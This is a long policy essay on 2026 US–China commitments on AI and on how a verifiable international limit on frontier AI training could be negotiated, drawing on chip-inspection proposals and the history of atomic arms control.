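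Neither government could tell whether the other was keeping the Shenzhen commitment. Satellites can show that missiles have left their launchers, but not whether a person or a program gave the order. Records from inside the command system might show this, but they would also reveal how the country sharing them makes decisions and how quickly. Neither government has publicly explained how it would monitor compliance.

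Whether the commitment lasts depends for now on the two leaders. Congress had no part in it but could put the American half into law. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces' use of AI, but neither has passed. Meanwhile, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities.

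### Regulation, speed and chips

In a speech during the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of super intelligence and would not permit it. He then told a Fox News correspondent that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The two positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a bargain between two governments. A Chinese spokesman, by contrast, wanted the United Nations to have a central role, though he also called the bilateral talks an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

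None of the texts from the 2026 summits includes a request for developers in either country to slow down. After the September summit, Trump claimed that China wanted to halt American progress because the United States was far ahead, and said the leaders had not spent much time on the subject (Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*). The Chinese statements from May and September contain no such proposal, and in May Beijing's spokesman spoke of promoting AI's development as well as governing it. Bessent told CNBC after Shenzhen that the United States "must stay ahead".

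On 16 November the Commerce Department further limited Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose departments had helped draft the rule, sat beside Trump at the meeting. China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. Washington can enforce export controls without Chinese consent, so it can try to slow its rival without accepting a limit on itself. The controls also give Beijing a reason to suspect that Washington will use any technical information China shares to decide what to restrict next.

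### Did it take the leaders to open the subject?

Some evidence supports the view that only leaders could have started these talks. China had refused the Seoul pledge, but Xi accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons in Lima. American officials would have found it hard to propose AI safety talks to Beijing without Trump's approval, given how often he attacks regulation. The two governments held their first AI discussion under Trump's current administration four months after he and Xi had agreed to hold one.

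Critics can answer that summits make continued talking look like progress. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thinks the three summits of 2026 served Xi's aim "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". The clearest results also came after work by officials. Both governments published the nuclear sentence in nearly identical words, and Bessent had discussed the incident channel with Chinese officials before the presidents approved it. The Shenzhen commitment is the vaguest of the three results and the only one that neither government has put in writing.

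More preparation might not have produced much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results could already be close to the most the relationship would allow. That would explain why there is no inspection scheme, but not why nothing on military AI was put in writing. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen the same day, so a joint text was possible. Either nobody had drafted one on military AI, or the two sides could not agree on the wording.

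Trump has said that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). There, the two governments could publish the military commitment in matching words, as they did with the nuclear commitment in 2024, and name the offices that will answer the incident channel. Neither step would require them to reveal anything about their models or weapons.

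## What a verifiable limit on AI development would require of its negotiators

None of the commitments from the 2026 summits limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. A government that accepted such a limit would need to know whether its rival was secretly training a larger system. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) used earlier research and 18 expert interviews to work out how it might find out. They looked at projects that occupy thousands of high-end AI chips for several months, since training the most advanced models takes at least that much. They propose accounting for the chips rather than for electricity, which has too many other uses, or for data and algorithms, which take up almost no space.

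### What inspectors would have to confirm

Under this scheme, AI companies and cloud providers would declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to confirm four things:

- The companies really did the work they declared.
- The work kept to the rules, for example because the model passed a required safety test.
- The declared chips did no other large job.
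- Nobody has a large cluster that is missing from the declarations.

A government that wants to cheat will cheat where inspectors are least likely to notice. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. The chance of catching a careful cheat is then about 30 per cent, so negotiators cannot agree on how to monitor known sites and leave the hidden ones for later.

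Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, or "layers". Each could in principle cover all four points.

| Layer | What it observes | What a rival might learn | What does not exist yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | The code and data each chip processes | The model itself, if someone breaks the security | Chip designs secure enough for rivals to trust; software that identifies disguised work |
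| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips or servers | Much the same, if the tap has hidden functions | Suitable taps; a proven way to match the traffic to a declared job |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Little from the readings, but more from the records needed to explain them | Suitable sensors; tests for faked records; tamper-proof enclosures |
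| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Unrelated secrets, if reports go beyond the violation | Legal protection and a safe way to report |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Whatever an employee lets slip | Reliable lie detection, which a government could also abuse |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies and intercepted signals show | Anything the spies find | Nothing new, but other countries cannot easily check the findings |

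The features inside the chips would give inspectors the fullest view. "Secure boot" makes a chip run only approved system software, which could sign a record of each job. A second feature, Confidential Computing, could let inspectors test a rival's model and receive only a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted confidential safety tests using this technology with OpenMined and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. But the pilot involved a company that wanted the tests to work. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection on an Intel security module, and Baker and colleagues expect current AI chips to be hackable too. Replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

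Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips. If a meter showed that a data centre had used far more power than its declared job needed, inspectors would ask what else it had been doing. They could also repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run to check that the results roughly matched. This would require a "trusted cluster", a set of computers supplied and guarded by the inspectors, inside a building whose exits the inspected country controls. The Americans who developed the X-ray sensor for Votkinsk solved a similar problem, but they had a full-scale test site, and nobody has built the equivalent for AI.

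The three layers that rely on people need much less preparation, but they add protection only if they fail for different reasons. If three layers each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a hidden cluster and their failures are unrelated, at least one will succeed 87.5 per cent of the time. A security service that can frighten whistleblowers can probably also coach employees before their interviews, so whistleblowing and interviews may fail together.

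Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident of detecting large violations, but that cheaters will probably be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress.

### Terms a summit could settle at once

Two presidents could take several steps without waiting for new equipment. They could agree in an afternoon to make their companies declare large computing clusters, and could name the offices that would receive the declarations. They could promise to protect employees who report a breach through a confidential channel, although each country would then have to change its laws, and China's courts might not enforce the promise against the state. They could also set up a joint team of engineers to design taps and sensors and then try to defeat them.

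An agreement to cap the computing power used to train a model would have to define what counts as one cluster when the chips are in several buildings, and what counts as one training run when a company pauses and restarts it. It would also have to specify how many older chips equal one new one, where inspectors may attach their devices, and what information may leave the trusted cluster. Someone would have to show that the cap addresses the danger, because a model below it could still be harmful. If leaders announced a number before these questions were settled, their staffs would have to decide afterwards what it meant, as they did with the "10–15 per cent" by which Soviet and American missile silos could grow under SALT I.

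### Secrecy and the atomic bomb

American officials faced a similar problem in 1945, when they tried to write controls for a technology that few of them understood. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study this attempt for lessons about AI and other new technologies, and they blame secrecy for much of the poor thinking behind it.

Almost nobody could propose controls on the atomic bomb before Hiroshima, because so few people knew about it. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who did know, urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Churchill responded that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Roosevelt and Churchill made their own agreement on atomic cooperation, and kept it so secret that Harry Truman did not know of it when he became president.

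After the war General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the government's senior science administrators, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves's forecast relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so doubters could not examine his reasons. Secrecy rules also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing their case widely. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

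Even the armed forces were guessing how many atomic bombs the United States had. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. A government that believes it has hundreds of bombs and a twenty-year lead will probably offer too little in a negotiation, because it overestimates what it can do without an agreement.

### From the Acheson–Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

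In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to study international control of atomic energy. Acheson worked with David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. Groves tried to have his own technical advisers do the work, but Acheson and Lilienthal used a small group of consultants led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Oppenheimer taught the others the science and then drafted most of the report himself.

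The consultants concluded that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed a United Nations authority that would own all uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed. Governments could still run reactors on "denatured" fuel, which contained an additive meant to make it useless for weapons.

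The report was finished in March 1946. That month Truman appointed Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations, and let him change it. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's plan. He chose friends and associates as advisers, most of whom knew little about atomic energy.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet reply |
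|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Owned by the UN authority | Left largely to private industry | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages, with their final fate left open | Given up late in the process | Destroyed within three months |
| Early steps | Set up the authority, then begin the transfers | Survey Soviet uranium and other resources | Ban the weapons |
| Violations | Plants spread among countries to limit the harm | Swift punishment, with no Security Council veto | Penalties under national law, with the veto kept |

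The survey was the most damaging change. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to reveal both its research and its uranium before the United States gave up anything, and the Americans could then have stopped. Wallace also thought the dispute over the veto was pointless, since other countries could act against a violator whether or not the Security Council approved. Baruch still made the veto his main issue and told the American public how important it was, which made it harder for him to compromise.

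In December 1946 the plan received ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone understood this as a Soviet refusal.

### Which lessons concern procedure

Zaidi and Dafoe do not think better procedure would have saved the Baruch Plan. By August 1945 Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly as long as they could. The trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe was also severe, because inspections would have exposed Soviet weakness to a country that already had the bomb.

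Procedure affected the quality of the American proposals. Oppenheimer's small group worked quickly and produced the most detailed plan of the period, but the plan relied on denaturing, which other scientists attacked as impractical soon after the report became public. Wider review would probably have caught that mistake before publication. Later, Baruch's advisers lacked the knowledge to judge which of their changes mattered. The remedy for both problems was to have people with technical knowledge check the text after each revision.

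The role of Congress complicates the case for consultation. Byrnes's first attempt at atomic diplomacy, in late 1945, suffered because powerful sceptics in Congress, whom he had not consulted, worked against him. Truman seems to have learned from this and appointed Baruch because conservatives trusted him. But Baruch then made the plan harder for Moscow to accept. Truman could have asked him to defend the proposal in Washington and left the drafting to the people who had written it, although Baruch might have refused the job on those terms.

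This is a single case, and historians know much more about the American side than the Soviet one. It is better evidence of how errors get into a proposal than of how often they cause a proposal to fail.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Their authors point to several differences that would trouble a negotiator:

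- AI has uses throughout the economy, so a limit on it would cost far more than a limit on one kind of weapon.
- Private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled early nuclear research.
- Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.
- Once someone releases a trained model, others can copy it without limit. Nothing comparable happens with a bomb.
- Governments agreed after Hiroshima that the bomb was dangerous, but they still disagree about the dangers of AI.

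Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which nuclear arrangements would not work for AI. For example, most of the studies she reviewed doubt that governments could directly copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, although many people have proposed an AI version of it. The agency counts physical material, and even then it has trouble enforcing its rules.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out that inspectors can measure less about military AI than about nuclear missiles. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could use neutron detectors to tell an SS-20 missile from an SS-25, but no instrument can show that a military AI system will behave dangerously before it does so. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, also worry that the technology will change while diplomats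 are still negotiating. They say AI progress happens in small laboratories and computing clusters, which is true of many military applications but much less true of the largest models. Nuclear experience is therefore a better guide to a cap on large training runs than to the promise of human control that Trump and Xi discussed in Shenzhen.

The review also points to a political problem that better instruments would not solve. One of the studies it covers argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that the Baruch Plan failed because it looked like an attempt to preserve an American lead. A cap on AI would also raise the question of whether to preserve an American lead. An equal limit on computing power would give China a chance to catch up, while a limit based on what each country already had would keep the United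 States ahead. The treaty's wording could not hide that choice, and the presidents would have to make it themselves.

### Buying chips before a limit

The arithmetic of building missile launchers before a treaty also applies to AI chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 1,000,000 chips, its companies buy 50,000 a month, and talks on a limit last 12 months. The companies expect the treaty to count the chips they hold when it is signed, so they double their purchases.

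- At the normal rate they would have ended with 1,600,000 chips.
- They end with 2,200,000 instead, which makes the baseline 37.5 per cent higher.
- If the treaty then makes everyone switch off a quarter of their chips, they keep 1,650,000 running. That is more than they would have had if nobody had proposed a limit.

Progress in chip design makes the problem worse. If each new chip has twice the computing power of an old one, the country finishes with the equivalent of 3.4 million old chips instead of 2.2 million, about 55 per cent more.

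Real companies might not be able to double their purchases, because chip factories cannot expand that fast, but a rush could still move chips from one country to another. American export controls restrict what Chinese companies can buy, so a baseline set when the agreement is signed would favour the United States, and Beijing would have good reason to reject it.

If the treaty back-dated the baseline to the start of the talks, the 1.2 million chips bought since then would not count toward their owners' allowances. At $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $36 billion, and their owners would lobby hard against switching them off. They would be less likely to buy the chips if they believed the governments would keep to that date.

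Charles Evans Hughes had a list of battleships when he back-dated his limits in 1921. A president could announce a back-dated limit on AI chips just as suddenly, but could not produce a list of the chips by surprise. Officials would first need to know how many chips the manufacturers had sold, who had resold them, which ones were in foreign data centres and how many had been smuggled. A 1 per cent error in a count of 1,000,000 chips is 10,000 chips, enough for the kind of cluster that inspectors would be looking for.

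Baker and colleagues suggest tracking random samples of chips from the factory until their owners destroy them. This could work well if the register of chips is complete. If 1 per cent of the registered chips were in a hidden data centre, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors cannot sample a chip that never entered the register, so the manufacturers' records matter more than the size of the sample.

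Each government could start such a register under its own laws, long before any talks. Companies might guess that a limit would follow and begin buying, but the register would record those purchases, and negotiators could later choose an earlier cutoff date that excluded them. Good records therefore make surprise less necessary. Distrust would remain, since Washington would still want to check a Chinese register against evidence other than Beijing's word.

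### The companies that hold the facts

A government negotiating a limit on AI would depend on companies for much of its information. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, developers would have to declare their models, training data, code and records of chip use. Their engineers would know better than any diplomat how to hide a large computing job inside an innocent one. American and Chinese diplomats could know as little about their own companies' work as Soviet diplomats in SALT I knew about their own army's weapons.

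Companies also have a stake in the answers. The only developer that has tested a new model can win arguments by citing secrets nobody else can see, as Groves could. Chip makers have their own reasons to resist, because stronger security can make a chip slower or delay its release.

Negotiators could involve experts who do not work for AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading part in arms control. The atomic scientists' record is mixed but encouraging. They predicted the timing of the Soviet bomb much better than Groves did, but politicians often dismissed them. The diplomat George Kennan wrote in 1946 that the scientists he had met were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" and kept him away from policy. Researchers who want to influence a treaty will need allies in government as well as good evidence.

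Asking companies for help also risks warning them that a limit is coming. Governments can reduce this risk by keeping technical work on verification separate from planning for the limit itself. Engineers could spend years testing taps and sensors without knowing whether their government will ever propose a limit. Only a few officials would need to know the proposed number and date.

The text would also have to settle who is responsible for a violation. A company in one country may rent chips in another, and the chips' owner may not know what they are used for. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report what they could reasonably have noticed. Failing to report would count against them, giving governments a reason to watch their own companies closely.

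### A private deal, or warnings first

The best argument for a private deal between leaders is that they could explore a limit before companies start buying chips and opponents start campaigning. Zaidi and Dafoe criticise secrecy but accept that it sometimes allows a conciliatory gesture that a hostile public would punish, such as Nixon's opening to China. Only the two presidents could decide whether the cap should be equal or preserve the American lead, so it makes sense for them to discuss this in private.

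Negotiators could not settle every question alone. Henry Kissinger, known for his back-channel diplomacy, wrote about controlling AI with the political scientist Graham Allison in 2023. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the two men wanted serious talks with China and also wanted Congress to set up a commission of AI, military and policy experts.

Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it is too early for limits on military AI, because governments are still working out what they want from it. In the meantime they favour confidence-building measures, which reduce risk by sharing information and leave each country free to build what it likes. One example is the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026. More ambitiously, each government could tell the other where its large clusters are. This would reveal much less than describing what the chips are doing, and there is a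 precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Warnings would not slow anyone down, and a government might use them to learn how far behind it is. But exchanging lists of clusters would begin to build the baseline that a later cap would need. If the lists were false, both governments would find out before giving up anything important.

### If each side expects the other to cheat

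Some people think no government would keep to a limit on AI. Groves argued similarly about the bomb. In January 1946 he told Congress that the choice was between an enforceable agreement to outlaw atomic weapons and American supremacy, and he plainly expected supremacy. Modern sceptics can add that software is easy to copy and that a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is running.

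Nobody has yet shown that taps or sensors can catch a skilled cheat, and Baker and colleagues accept that violations will get easier as chips and algorithms improve. They don't expect any limit to hold back a given level of capability forever. At best it would allow time to prepare defences.

The sceptics' case is weaker for very large projects, which need thousands of chips, a great deal of power and many employees for months. It also leaves open what to do instead. Hatz's review covers one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to gain a decisive lead. Like a treaty, this would require good monitoring, because a government would have to know what its rival was training before deciding whether to attack. It would have to find this out without inspectors, and if it guessed wrong, it might sabotage an ordinary data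 centre and start the conflict it was trying to prevent.

### Deciding how a limit ends

A government may refuse a limit because it can't see how it would ever get out of it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines eight earlier agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None set conditions under which it would end because its purpose had been achieved. Most only provided a way for an unhappy member to leave.

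Finke imagines a treaty, signed by China and the members of NATO, that caps the computing power used to train a model. He recommends that it run for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for safely raising the cap. Any member could leave in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He chose four months because that is how long the fastest builders have taken to complete a large AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started catching up. By comparison, the Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice.

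This arrangement would let governments sign before they had solved the hardest technical question. It would also create a second rush, because developers who expected the limit to lapse could spend its last year buying chips and preparing data centres, as Finke recognises. A treaty would therefore have to control purchases as well as training until the limit lapsed.

His priorities are more doubtful. He thinks it matters most that the conditions for raising the cap reflect the real danger, and less that they are easy to verify. But a slightly crude condition that both governments can check may last longer than an accurate one that they can't. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about what counted as a "heavy" missile, which is a much simpler question than whether AI has become safe.

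The fixed cap would also weaken by itself. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, after three years a model trained under the cap would match one that had originally needed eight times as much. The new organisation might have to lower the cap to hold models to the same level of capability, and governments would find that much harder to accept than raising it.

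### Writing the terms in advance

People outside government have already proposed terms for limiting AI. Scher and colleagues' 2025 proposal, which Finke uses as his model, would cap the computing power used for training. One condition for relaxing the cap is an "established consensus" that methods for keeping superintelligent AI under control are effective. Anyone can now ask whose consensus would count, and whether one government could block it by finding a few experts who disagreed. Debating these questions now is far better than debating them after two presidents have signed an agreement that includes the phrase.

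Advance drafting of this kind gives leaders some of the benefits of consultation without giving much warning. Companies might double their chip purchases if a foreign ministry published a proposal, but they are unlikely to do so if a few researchers published one. Presidents who wanted a quick agreement on AI could choose from clauses that specialists had already criticised, much as the experts at Reykjavik worked from warhead limits that their staffs had studied.

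The drafts would still contain blanks that outside researchers could not fill. Researchers can define a cluster and propose a baseline date, but they cannot find out how many chips each country held on that date or make a rival's engineers test a network tap. Governments would have to start that work themselves, probably years before they knew whether they wanted a limit.
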